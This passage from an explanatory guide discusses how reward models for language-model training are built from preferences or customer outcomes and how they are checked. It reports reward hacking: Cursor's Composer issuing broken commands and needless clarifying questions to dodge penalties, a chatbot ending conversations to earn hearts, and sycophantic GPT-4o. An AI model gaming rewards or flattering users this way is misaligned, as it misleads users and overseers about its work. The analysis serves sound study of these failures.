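The trained models are well ahead on RewardBench and behind on the other two, as would be expected if training had fitted them closely to one kind of comparison. All three models are old, and both prompted and trained graders have since improved, so the averages are weak evidence of which kind would score higher today. The retailer could still have the same problem, with a reward model that does very well on pairs like the 5,000 from its managers and badly on the replies that a changing policy produces.

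The newest alternative, the *decision model*, is cheaper than either. It answers a question with a probability, a choice or a score, and writes no explanation. It is a judge because its standard comes from a prompt, although from the outside it looks like a scalar reward model. OpenAI's guide *Decisions* lists scoring text against a rubric as one use. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), the service runs GPT-6 Luna up to ten times faster than the company's ordinary interface does.

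Willison (2026), in *Release*, gives the price of OpenAI's model as 10 cents per million tokens read, with no charge for output, and the price of Jev, a rival from TypeSafe, as 4.2 cents. These prices overturn the earlier cost comparison. On the same assumptions, grading the retailer's 800,000 short replies would cost $120 with OpenAI's model and $50 with Jev. The self-hosted reward model also costs $50 a run, after $30,000 of preparation. It would save the retailer $70 a run compared with OpenAI's model, so recovering the $30,000 would take 429 training runs, and it would save nothing compared with Jev. Even for long transcripts, recovering the money would take 22 runs against OpenAI's model. Asking a separate question for each of five criteria could multiply the judges' bills by up to five, but they would still be far below GPT-4.1's. Price is now hardly a reason to train a grader, though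 the old complaints about confidentiality and about vendors changing their models apply to these services too.

Decision models can also improve a policy during training. Liu (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, used one to assess every step that a small agent took, with one question per environment, and added the standardised answers to the agent's advantages. Compared with GRPO on final results alone, success rose by more than 20 points on simulated household tasks and by more than ten on simulated web shopping. The method also beat PPO, although it needed no step labels or fine-tuning of the decision model. In both environments, however, a program can tell whether the agent succeeded, so the decision model only had to distribute credit for a result that was already reliable. No program can check in the same way whether a reply about a broken kettle is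 sympathetic.

A company that tries this should examine the probabilities before relying on them. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warns that many people accept the default threshold of 0.5 without checking whether it suits their task. The threshold matters if the retailer turns an answer into a pass-or-fail gate. If the retailer uses the probability itself as the reward, it needs no threshold, but small, meaningless differences in probability between replies will affect the training.

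Preference data is useful to a company even if it prompts a grader instead of training one. A language model can compare the preferred and rejected replies in each pair and propose criteria that the managers never wrote down. The company can then keep the criteria that predict which reply was preferred in other pairs. Training becomes worthwhile when experts still agree with one another about cases that no written criterion gets right. Training is also more attractive if confidentiality or cost limits the company to a small grader, which has more to learn.

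The retailer can grade different parts of its standard in different ways. Its refund rules are easy to state, and they change every year or so, so they suit a program or a judge with the current policy in its prompt. Its house style changes slowly, and its managers can recognise it more easily than they can describe it, so house style is probably the part that warrants its own trained weights, if any part does.

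## Learning the reward from customer behaviour and business results

Managers' verdicts are expensive, but a company whose assistant is already in use also has records of how customers responded, such as whether they clicked on an advertisement or reopened a support ticket. An *outcome-trained reward model*, such as the ticket classifier described earlier, learns from these events. The labels are plentiful and inexpensive, and they come from customers, whose priorities may differ from the managers'.

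### Predicting an event

A reward model trained on comparisons estimates which reply a manager would call better, while one trained on outcomes estimates the chance that a certain event will follow a reply. Managers can misjudge a reply, but they are at least judging which reply is better. A customer who closes the chat window hasn't said which reply is better, so the company needs a separate reason to believe that closed windows go with good replies.

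In the simplest version, each past reply is labelled 1 if the event followed and 0 if it didn't. The reward model outputs a probability p, and the loss is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. Over many similar replies, the loss is lowest when p equals the share that were followed by the event. If 80% of customers who received a link to the upload page never reopened their tickets, the model should give such replies 0.8. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, which is meaningful only relative to other scores, p estimates how likely the event is.

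A reward model is outcome-trained if its labels record customer behaviour or business results, whatever format the labels take. Meta trained one on pairs of texts with the Bradley-Terry loss, as is done with human comparisons, but each label recorded which text drew more clicks per view instead of which one a person preferred.

### Clicks on advertisements

That reward model belongs to AdLlama, which suggests variations on the text of Facebook advertisements. According to *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025), advertisers had long tested several human-written texts for one ad while keeping the image, title and targeting the same. Meta took pairs of texts from these tests and, in each pair, marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred.

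The team also trained a reward model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. This is probably because much of the difference in clicks between unrelated ads comes from the product and the picture, which are the same for two texts from the same ad.

Meta then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against the reward model. It added a length penalty to the usual KL penalty because the policy tended to write ads that were too long.

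From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to use either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate curated ads. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% against 3.1%. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for the increase, so the trial is fairly good evidence that AdLlama raised click-through rates, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

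Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, but not more ads. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may have come from having more variations available. The other group had a model trained by imitation, so the trial can't show whether training with the reward model worked better than DPO would have on the same pairs.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they use clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. An exaggerated ad can attract clicks that don't lead to sales. The published results cover only clicks, so they don't show how many of the extra visitors bought anything.

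### Hearts for a chatbot

Another Meta team trained on hearts left by users of the Meta AI chatbot, a signal even further from a purchase. Users leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, by pressing and holding a message. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called P[Love] to predict whether a message would get one.

Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the team built a training set of one million messages in which 10% had hearts. Raising the share multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so a P[Love] score of 0.5 corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. This does not change the ranking of responses, but reading the score as a probability would greatly overstate the chance of a heart.

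The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with user retention. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. These are correlations, and users who like the chatbot from the start may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

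P[Love] was very good at predicting hearts for models that had not trained against it. Over ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues then used it as a reward, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested each on at least a million live prompts:

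| Weight on P[Love] | Change in rate of hearts | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

With the heaviest weight on P[Love], the policy ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned this correlation correctly, but saying goodbye doesn't make a conversation pleasant, and the policy could do it far more easily than it could hold a pleasant conversation.

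The farewells were the obvious fault, but they probably explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. They appeared in about 2,080 more responses per 100,000 than before. Even if each one doubled the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, that would add only about two hearts per 100,000 responses, but the actual increase was 28. Most of the gain probably came from a warmer tone, which the team noticed when reading the responses and confirmed with a sentiment classifier. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

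A retailer might welcome a warmer tone but would care more about P[Love]'s other faults. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users seldom react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias against refusals, so the team relied on the safety reward model to offset it.

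### Resolved tickets

In customer service, a reward model can predict a business result, such as whether the customer's problem was resolved. Intercom trained its model Fin Apex to resolve these problems. VentureBeat reported, using figures from Intercom, that Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of issues without a human agent, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The two-point difference means about 7% fewer unresolved issues. Intercom also reported a larger gain at one large gaming company, whose resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% when it switched to Apex.

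VentureBeat described Apex's training as reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes". Intercom has not disclosed whether the reward came from a learned reward model, but there is good reason to suspect that it did. In February 2026, before Apex was announced, Intercom's chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, said on the podcast Chain of Thought that the company had built a "resolution model" to stand in for the customer's signal and fed its output into reinforcement learning. Other parts of the reward covered the length of answers and the use of bullet points, and openly available models served as judges. Reid was describing the company's training in general, at a time when a Claude model still wrote Fin's main answers.

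The company has since renamed itself Fin, after its product, and Salesforce completed its purchase of the company in September (Salesforce, 2026). Fin reports that its newer model, Apex 2.0, achieves 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. The 8.6% cannot be added to the earlier 73.1%, because confirmed resolutions are a narrower category than resolutions. Apex 2.0 also has a stronger base model and new training data, so the improvement is weak evidence about the reward.

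### Two customers and one closed ticket

When a reward model is trained on support tickets, it matters whether the customer confirmed that the problem was solved. A customer who has received a refund leaves the ticket closed, but so does one who has given up. Training on closed tickets gives both cases the label 1, so the model can predict closures perfectly without learning which replies help.

Suppose the retailer tried two replies on 100 customers each, all with faulty goods and all entitled to their money:

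| Reply | Got the refund | Gave up | Reopened the ticket | Tickets left closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the upload page | 80 | 5 | 15 | 85 |
| Demands the original box and a posted receipt | 30 | 60 | 10 | 90 |

The obstructive reply wins, by 0.90 to 0.85. Group-relative training would then make it more likely, however narrow the win.

Reid calls the result of this kind of training a "deflection machine". Intercom guards against it by counting two kinds of resolution. In a *soft resolution*, Fin answers and offers a human agent, and the customer leaves without replying. In a *hard resolution*, the customer says that the answer worked, or at least says thanks. Reid puts the hard resolution rate at about 30% to 40% of the soft rate, and Intercom expects this ratio to stay roughly constant when it changes models.

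The same check would catch the retailer's obstructive reply. If 40% of the customers who got their refund confirmed it, there would be 32 confirmations after the first reply and 12 after the second. Training on confirmations instead of closures would reverse the ranking.

A model rewarded for confirmations could collect more of them by promising refunds at once, since customers say thanks before finding out that the promise was false. Rewarding confirmations also penalises correct refusals, as rewarding hearts does. Someone who wants to return an undamaged toaster after the deadline will not confirm that "no" resolved the problem, so a reward model trained on confirmations would tend to favour refunds that the retailer's rules forbid. The retailer could instead use its accounts to check whether customers who were entitled to a refund received it. This is a better signal, but a program or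 a person has to establish who was entitled, so the company is again relying on a judgement of what the right answer was.

Pricing can also affect how a vendor defines "resolved". Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolved interaction, so a broader definition could raise its revenue as well as its policy's reward. A retailer that buys such a service should ask how the vendor counts conversations in which the customer stops replying.

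### Delay, confounding and missing feedback

The most informative events often arrive last. A customer might thank the assistant within a minute, receive the refund after a week and decide after a year whether to shop there again. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model than heart reactions. By the time a year of purchases has been recorded, the retailer will have changed its assistant and perhaps its refund policy, and many other things will have influenced the customer.

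An influence that affects both the reply and the event is a *confounder*, and it can mislead a reward model even when feedback is immediate. If the retailer's old assistant sent short replies to easy questions and long ones to difficult complaints, short replies will have better recorded results. A reward model given the customer's question can partly allow for this, but not for anything missing from its input. Intercom found that slower answers lead to more resolutions, including hard ones, perhaps because customers think the assistant has done more work. Longer answers take longer to produce, so their length can appear to resolve more issues when the wait is the cause. A reward model trained on those records without data on the wait would teach the policy to write longer answers.

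Missing feedback is the most common difficulty. Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as 0, so a 0 could mean that the reader disliked the response, liked it without giving it a heart, or didn't know the feature existed. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-completion model on its users' choices, treats a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't accept it within ten seconds, although the programmer may still have been thinking.

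Leaving out the cases with no feedback can be worse. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model Composer on the responses of live users. It originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Later, Composer began asking needless clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it hadn't written. The retailer's assistant could likewise avoid penalties by asking every difficult customer for another photograph.

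Jackson and colleagues describe "reward logic" that turns users' behaviour into scores, but mention no learned reward model. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of interactions, updates the weights, tests the result and can release a new version about every five hours. In a randomised test of Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users, who will notice it because they are trying to get work done. They admit that this holds only as far as the reward captures what users want. Cursor's staff caught the clarifying questions through monitoring.

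Few companies could copy this, because Cursor has a very large number of users and usually gets a user's response within an hour. The retailer has neither advantage. Its best reason to train a reward model on outcomes is that GRPO also needs scores for replies that no customer sees.

### What a randomised trial can settle

A randomised trial deals with confounding by assigning customers to models at random. Difficult complaints and impatient customers are then spread about equally across both groups, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce must come from the models. Meta and Intercom use such trials to test finished policies. The retailer could also use one to collect training data, by choosing at random between two acceptable replies and recording what each customer does. The reward model would then learn from differences in behaviour that the replies caused.

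Detecting small improvements requires large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the resolution rate from 71% to 73%, at the usual 5% significance level, the retailer would need about 7,900 conversations in each group. To detect a rise of a tenth of a percentage point, it would need about 3.2 million in each. Reid says that Intercom cares about a tenth of a point, and that its test of switching from GPT to Claude covered several million interactions. Most companies will be able to detect only large effects.

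Han and colleagues also assigned users to models at random but calculated the uncertainty as if each prompt came from a different person. Some people leave hearts constantly and others never do, so the true uncertainty is greater. The 28% increase would almost certainly remain statistically significant after a correction, but the 9.7% increase might not, because even its uncorrected 95% range runs from below 1% to nearly 19%.

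Randomisation cannot establish whether a closed ticket means that the problem was solved or that the customer gave up. If the retailer tested its two kettle replies on a million customers, it could measure precisely how many more tickets the obstructive reply leaves closed, but it would have to ask customers to learn how many had given up. If it phoned 200 randomly chosen customers who had gone quiet, and all of them answered, it could estimate the share who had given up to within about seven percentage points.

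### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic, despite having a randomised trial and a great many users. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own explanation, reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people can favour answers that agree with them.

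OpenAI attributes the sycophancy only partly to the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say how it turned the ratings into a reward, so the episode is evidence about training on users' approval and not specifically about learned reward models.

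OpenAI's checks before release did not stop it from releasing a sycophantic model. Its evaluations on fixed test sets looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the small randomised test, users seemed to like the new model, but that test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which favour a model trained to earn approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

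OpenAI finished releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Friday 25 April. In response to what it had seen by Sunday, it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI also promised to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the trial results look good.

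Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, went further in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. That seems too strong for a company with a narrow task. The retailer can check whether its assistant has begun agreeing with customers who are wrong about the refund policy, because the policy is written down. OpenAI had no such document for most of what people discuss with ChatGPT.

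### Consent and data rights

A company needs the right to use its customers' conversations as training data. Managers are paid to label replies and do so knowingly, while customers who write in about a refund just want their money back. When a vendor such as Intercom runs the assistant, the question of rights involves the vendor, the business that hired it and the customer.

Intercom trains only on conversations that involved Fin, leaving out those between its customers' human agents and the public. According to Doyle, in *AI model training and fine-tuning*, it first removes details that could identify a person, directly or indirectly, and references to the business concerned. It still treats the result as subject to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It excludes some businesses automatically:

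- those with a business associate agreement, the contract that American law requires for handling health data
- those whose data it hosts in the European Union or Australia
- those on negotiated contracts signed before September 2025, which lacked the necessary clause
- those on trial accounts
- those that have already opted out

Any other business can opt out, and Intercom processes the request within 30 days. After that, it will not use the business's data to create further training data. This wording doesn't commit Intercom to deleting existing training data or retraining models that have learned from it. The page offers no separate opt-out for people who write to the business for help.

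Exclusions like these change what a reward model learns. If few hospitals or European companies remain in the data, the model will learn little about how their customers behave, and its predictions about them will be based mostly on data from other customers. A company should therefore compare the excluded groups with the rest before relying on the scores for both.

Once the retailer deletes the order number from a conversation, it can no longer look up whether the customer received the refund. It should therefore add the outcome to the conversation record before removing the identifiers, which means deciding in advance how long to wait for the outcome and keeping identifiable records until then.

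## Checking a reward model before training against it

A training run against a faulty reward model can look healthy because the rising score comes from the reward model itself. The retailer should therefore look for faults before training. It can test whether the reward model agrees with verdicts left out of its training data, whether its probabilities are accurate, whether it separates replies to the same prompt, and whether its scores stay stable under changes that should not matter. However, a reward model can do well on any of these tests and still train a bad policy.

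### Agreement with held-out verdicts

A reward model's *accuracy* is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the reply the manager chose. To measure it, the retailer sets aside perhaps 500 of its 5,000 verdicts and never trains on them. It should keep all pairs from one conversation on the same side of the split, because they are almost the same question. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the test cannot distinguish a reward model that is right 75% of the time from one that is right 77%.

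Held-out accuracy is most useful for choosing training settings, such as the number of passes through the data. Developers usually stop after one pass, but eight of the 18 best reward models trained for *RewardBench 2* had two. The retailer can train a model each way and compare the two on its 500 pairs.

Accuracy is misleading when the test pairs differ from the replies the reward model will have to grade. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained several reward models on different mixtures of a public dataset and pairs written by the policy. The model trained only on public data was right on 76% of public pairs and 59% of the policy's own, while the one trained only on the policy's responses was right on 63% and 66%. A test on public data would therefore have picked the model that was less accurate on the policy's responses.

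A crude rule can also outscore some trained reward models. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. On the harder prompts, a baseline that favours verbose responses agreed with voters 59.8% of the time, more often than five of the 13 trained reward models. On questions with checkable answers, the same baseline was right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

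### The limit set by human disagreement

A reward model can't match every labeller's judgement when labellers disagree. In their 2022 work on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. The first two figures are close, but this doesn't mean the reward models had reached the highest possible accuracy.

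Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen labeller picks the more popular of two replies. Two labellers agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

A perfect reward model would always pick the reply that most labellers prefer, so it would sometimes disagree with an individual labeller. If every pair of replies were equally contentious, 72.6% agreement between labellers would mean that a perfect model matched a single labeller's verdict 83.6% of the time. If labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would match 72.6% of the time. The ceiling for InstructGPT's reward models was therefore between about 73% and 84%, and their accuracy may have been anywhere from at the ceiling to 11 points below it.

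The retailer can narrow this down with the few hundred pairs it gives to several managers. It can also raise the ceiling by testing the reward model against the managers' majority vote. In the earlier example, where one manager in four dissents on every pair, using the majority of three managers raises the ceiling from 75% to 84%. An accuracy well above the ceiling suggests that some test pairs have leaked into the training data.

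### Calibration

The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a probability, and a reward model is *calibrated* if those probabilities are right. Among the pairs where it gives one reply an 80% chance of being preferred, managers should have chosen that reply about 80% of the time. The retailer might find this in its 500 held-out pairs:

| Predicted chance for the higher-scoring reply | Pairs | Managers chose it | Gap |
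|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 54% | 1 point |
| 65% | 100 | 61% | 4 points |
| 80% | 150 | 68% | 12 points |
| 95% | 150 | 82% | 13 points |

Among pairs predicted at 80%, managers really preferred the higher-scoring reply only 68% of the time. The margin of error for that row is about seven points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The average gap, weighted by the number of pairs, is the *expected calibration error*, here 8.5 points. (*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models' uncertainty, counts each pair in both orders, so that it makes no difference which reply comes first.)

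This reward model is overconfident, which can be corrected by dividing every score by 1.9. This turns the 80% predictions into 67% and the 95% predictions into 82% without changing the order of any pair. Group-relative advantages also stay the same if the algorithm divides by the group's spread. Calibration still matters when the scale of the scores matters, such as when adding a bonus for the right purchase date, setting a threshold for human review, or subtracting a KL penalty from the reward.

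Training on labels tends to improve calibration and accuracy together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 26.7% and an accuracy of 70% for a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters. Of two trained reward models of that size, one had an error of 10.6% and an accuracy of 81%, and the other had an error of 5.2% and an accuracy of 91%. Among the public reward models tested in *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), the well-calibrated ones also tended to be accurate, but the link was imperfect.

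A reward model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If it gives every reply the same score, it predicts 50% for every pair, and it is right half the time when each pair is counted in both orders. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that error measures of this type can favor a model that always returns the average. Opposite errors can also cancel. For example, the 80% row would look perfect if the reward model were right on 95% of English questions and 65% of an equal number of Polish ones.

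When a reward model predicts an event, such as a resolved ticket, overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates because training favors outputs with high scores. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) measures overestimation with a "positive" Brier score. An ordinary Brier score averages the squared difference between the prediction and the observed success rate, while the positive version counts only predictions that were too high.

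### Separating replies to the same prompt

In reinforcement learning, a reward model mostly compares replies that one policy wrote to the same prompt, and these can be very similar. *Reward variance* measures how far apart their scores are. The retailer could use its current policy to generate 16 replies to each of 200 prompts, score them, calculate the variance for each prompt, and average the results. Before comparing two reward models, the retailer must put their scores on a common scale.

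A policy can't learn anything from a reward model that gives every response to a problem the same score. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a judge whose score is added to the result of a program that tests the answer. If the judge's scores are all the same, the combined reward ranks the responses exactly as the program alone would.

Razin and colleagues prove something less obvious, which is that low variance slows training however accurate the grader is. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the average variance, so a thousandth of the variance raises that minimum tenfold. A small example shows why. Here are two graders scoring the four kettle replies, with the true quality in the second column:

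| Reply | True quality | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, citing the 30-day limit | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.3 |
| Promises the money at once | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Asks for a photograph but gives nowhere to send it | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| Asks for a photograph and links to the upload page | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Variance | | 0.000125 | 0.0725 |

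If the four replies are equally likely and the advantage is the score minus the average score, a small update improves the policy's true quality in proportion to a sum over the replies. Each term is the reply's true quality minus the average quality, multiplied by its advantage. The sum is 0.01 for Grader A and 0.20 for Grader B, so the same small update improves the policy 20 times as much with Grader B, even though Grader B makes a mistake.

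Dividing by the group's spread, as GRPO usually does, reverses the result. The sums become 0.89 for Grader A and 0.74 for Grader B, so training is now slightly faster with the more accurate grader. But this holds only if Grader A's scores are exact, because the division magnifies small errors as well as real differences. Razin and colleagues similarly note that multiplying all the rewards by a constant amplifies the noise in the training signal, and it did not help in their preliminary experiments.

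Razin and colleagues' main experiment used an algorithm that does not divide by the spread of the rewards. They compressed the scores of the grader they treated as ground truth, without changing their order. This perfectly accurate grader improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that misranked a third of the pairs of the policy's own responses. After one pass through the prompts, real improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with a grader's reward variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The experiment compared only a handful of graders, one of them built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, and Razin and colleagues caution that the correlation for accuracy can vary with the reward models compared. The experiment does show that accuracy and variance measure different things, and that a grader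 needs both.

The same team found that the best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model can separate one policy's typical responses well but give nearly equal scores to another's. The retailer should therefore repeat the test when it changes its base model.

High variance can mislead as well. Of the four public reward models in the study, one had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate. *RewardBench 2* tests whether a reward model separates equally good answers, using questions that have several, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the differences among the correct answers.

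### Real differences and grader noise

A judge that writes out an assessment can give the same reply a 6 one time and a 7 the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same responses 50 times, and attributed 44.7% of the variance in their scores to this noise and the other 55.3% to differences between questions. Some of those differences would not help in training, because a group-relative advantage compares only replies to the same question.

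Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters screened their judges for noise before training against them. The method has four steps:

1. Take a fixed set of prompts, each with several responses, and score every response several times with identical settings.
2. Calculate how much the scores of each single response vary, and average this over all the responses. The result is the judge variance, which is pure noise.
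3. Pick one score at random for each response, as training would, subtract the group's average, and calculate the variance within the group. The average over many such draws is the advantage variance, which contains both noise and real differences.
4. Compare the two to find the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR.

A single score is the judge's average score for that response plus noise. If the noise is independent, the two variances add up, so subtracting the noise leaves the real differences. The formula is

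SNR² = advantage variance / judge variance − 1

If the advantage variance is 0.05 and the judge variance is 0.01, SNR² is 4 and the SNR is 2. The real differences have a variance of 0.04, which is four-fifths of the variance in the advantages the policy learns from. If the judge scored at random, the two variances would be equal and the SNR would be zero. An SNR near 1 means that signal and noise are about the same size.

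*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) describes how noise can flip the sign of an advantage, so that training makes a good reply less likely. If a reply is truly one standard deviation better than its group's average, the noise is normally distributed, and the group is large, the reply's advantage has the right sign 98% of the time at an SNR of 2, 84% at an SNR of 1, and 69% at an SNR of 0.5. Averaging four scores for each reply would cut the noise variance in the example to 0.0025 and double the SNR to 4, but would require four times as many scores.

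Thomson Reuters used the screen to reject noisy configurations, not to maximize the SNR. When a judge failed, the team could rewrite the prompt or the rubric, ask for fewer verdicts in one call, allow more reasoning, or move to a larger model. Chen and colleagues found that the SNR predicted whether a reward would rise during training. This is limited evidence, because a reward can rise without the answers improving.

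They acknowledge that passing the check shows that a judge is consistent, but only comparison with experts can show that it is consistent about the right things. For example, a judge that always gave longer replies higher marks would pass easily.

The screen also needs adapting for scalar reward models. They give the same reply the same score every time, so their judge variance is zero and they would all pass. The retailer could instead train several copies from different random starting points and use the variance between their scores. *RewardUQ* describes a version that takes less compute, in which the copies share one large network and differ only in a small final part. When the copies disagree on a reply, the training data did not settle its score, although copies trained on the same biased verdicts will share the bias.

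### Stress tests

A more direct way to test stability is to change a reply in a known way and score it again. The retailer could take 200 replies and make altered copies like these:

| Test | Change to the kettle reply | What should happen to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Three extra sentences repeat the advice | It stays the same or falls |
| Flattery | The reply opens by praising the customer's excellent question | It stays the same |
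| Reordering | The upload link comes before the explanation | It hardly changes |
| False citation | The reply firmly cites "section 4.2 of our returns policy" for a 30-day limit on faulty goods | It falls sharply |

A change in score is hard to interpret until the retailer converts it into a probability. If padding a reply adds 0.4 to its score, the reward model gives the padded copy a 60% chance of beating the original, and a policy that tries both versions will learn to pad. If the grader compares two replies side by side, the retailer should also run it with their order swapped. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* describes a training system that ran its judges on both orders and discarded pairs where the two verdicts cancelled out.

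The false citation is the most important test for a company with written rules, because hurried labellers may reward a reply that sounds authoritative. The retailer can produce examples in bulk by copying how *RewardBench 2* made its factuality questions. *RewardBench 2* prompted a language model to make subtle factual errors, had two other models check each response separately, and kept only the responses on which both checkers agreed. For refunds, a manager could check the responses against the policy instead.

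Some changes to a reply that look trivial matter. For example, a customer may find the link more easily at the top, in which case the reordered reply should score higher. Managers should therefore compare a sample of the altered replies with the originals before anybody treats a change in score as a fault. Stress tests also find only the weaknesses that somebody thought of, and a policy can find others during training.

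The retailer should also divide its results by product, language and type of customer. An overall accuracy of 78% can hide an accuracy of 55% for Polish-speaking customers, and the policy will learn from the bad scores as readily as from the good ones. Frick and colleagues found some evidence for judging a reward model by its worst category. They divided human votes into categories such as coding and easy prompts, and compared each reward model's results with how people rated the policy trained with it. Accuracy in the weaker categories predicted the ratings better than average accuracy did, with a correlation as high as 0.80. They compared only nine reward models, so the true correlation could easily be 0.3 or 0.95.

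Small groups need extra labels. If only 40 of the 500 held-out pairs are in Polish, the margin of error on the reward model's accuracy for Polish is about 13 percentage points. The retailer would do better to collect 200 more labels for each group it is worried about than to add 1,000 at random.

### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Teams usually measure accuracy to choose the reward model that will train the best policy. To test whether this works, several teams have trained policies against many reward models and compared the results.

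Accuracy predicts well how a reward model will perform in *best-of-n* selection, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one right response and three wrong ones, in areas such as factuality, safety and mathematics. *RewardBench 2* also tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 responses to tasks from seven other benchmarks. The models' scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

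The results were different for reinforcement learning, where the same team trained a policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The weakest produced poor policies, so the benchmark was useful for ruling those out. But reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies of about the same quality. Some top-scoring reward models did worse than these because they came from a different model family than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. The paper recommends copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than downloading the model itself. A retailer that tunes a Qwen model should also build its reward model on Qwen and train it on its own customers' questions.

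*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the paper accompanying *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, is more favourable to accuracy and used people to judge the policies. Frick and colleagues had nine reward models choose among responses to 8,000 prompts, used DPO to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each model's choices, and collected 12,190 blind votes on the resulting policies. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes better than any other measure they tried. Even so, four of the nine policies rated slightly below the untuned model, including the one trained with the largest reward model. Among the best reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. DPO also gives accuracy an advantage, because the responses were fixed in advance and no policy could drift towards ones that its reward model graded inaccurately.

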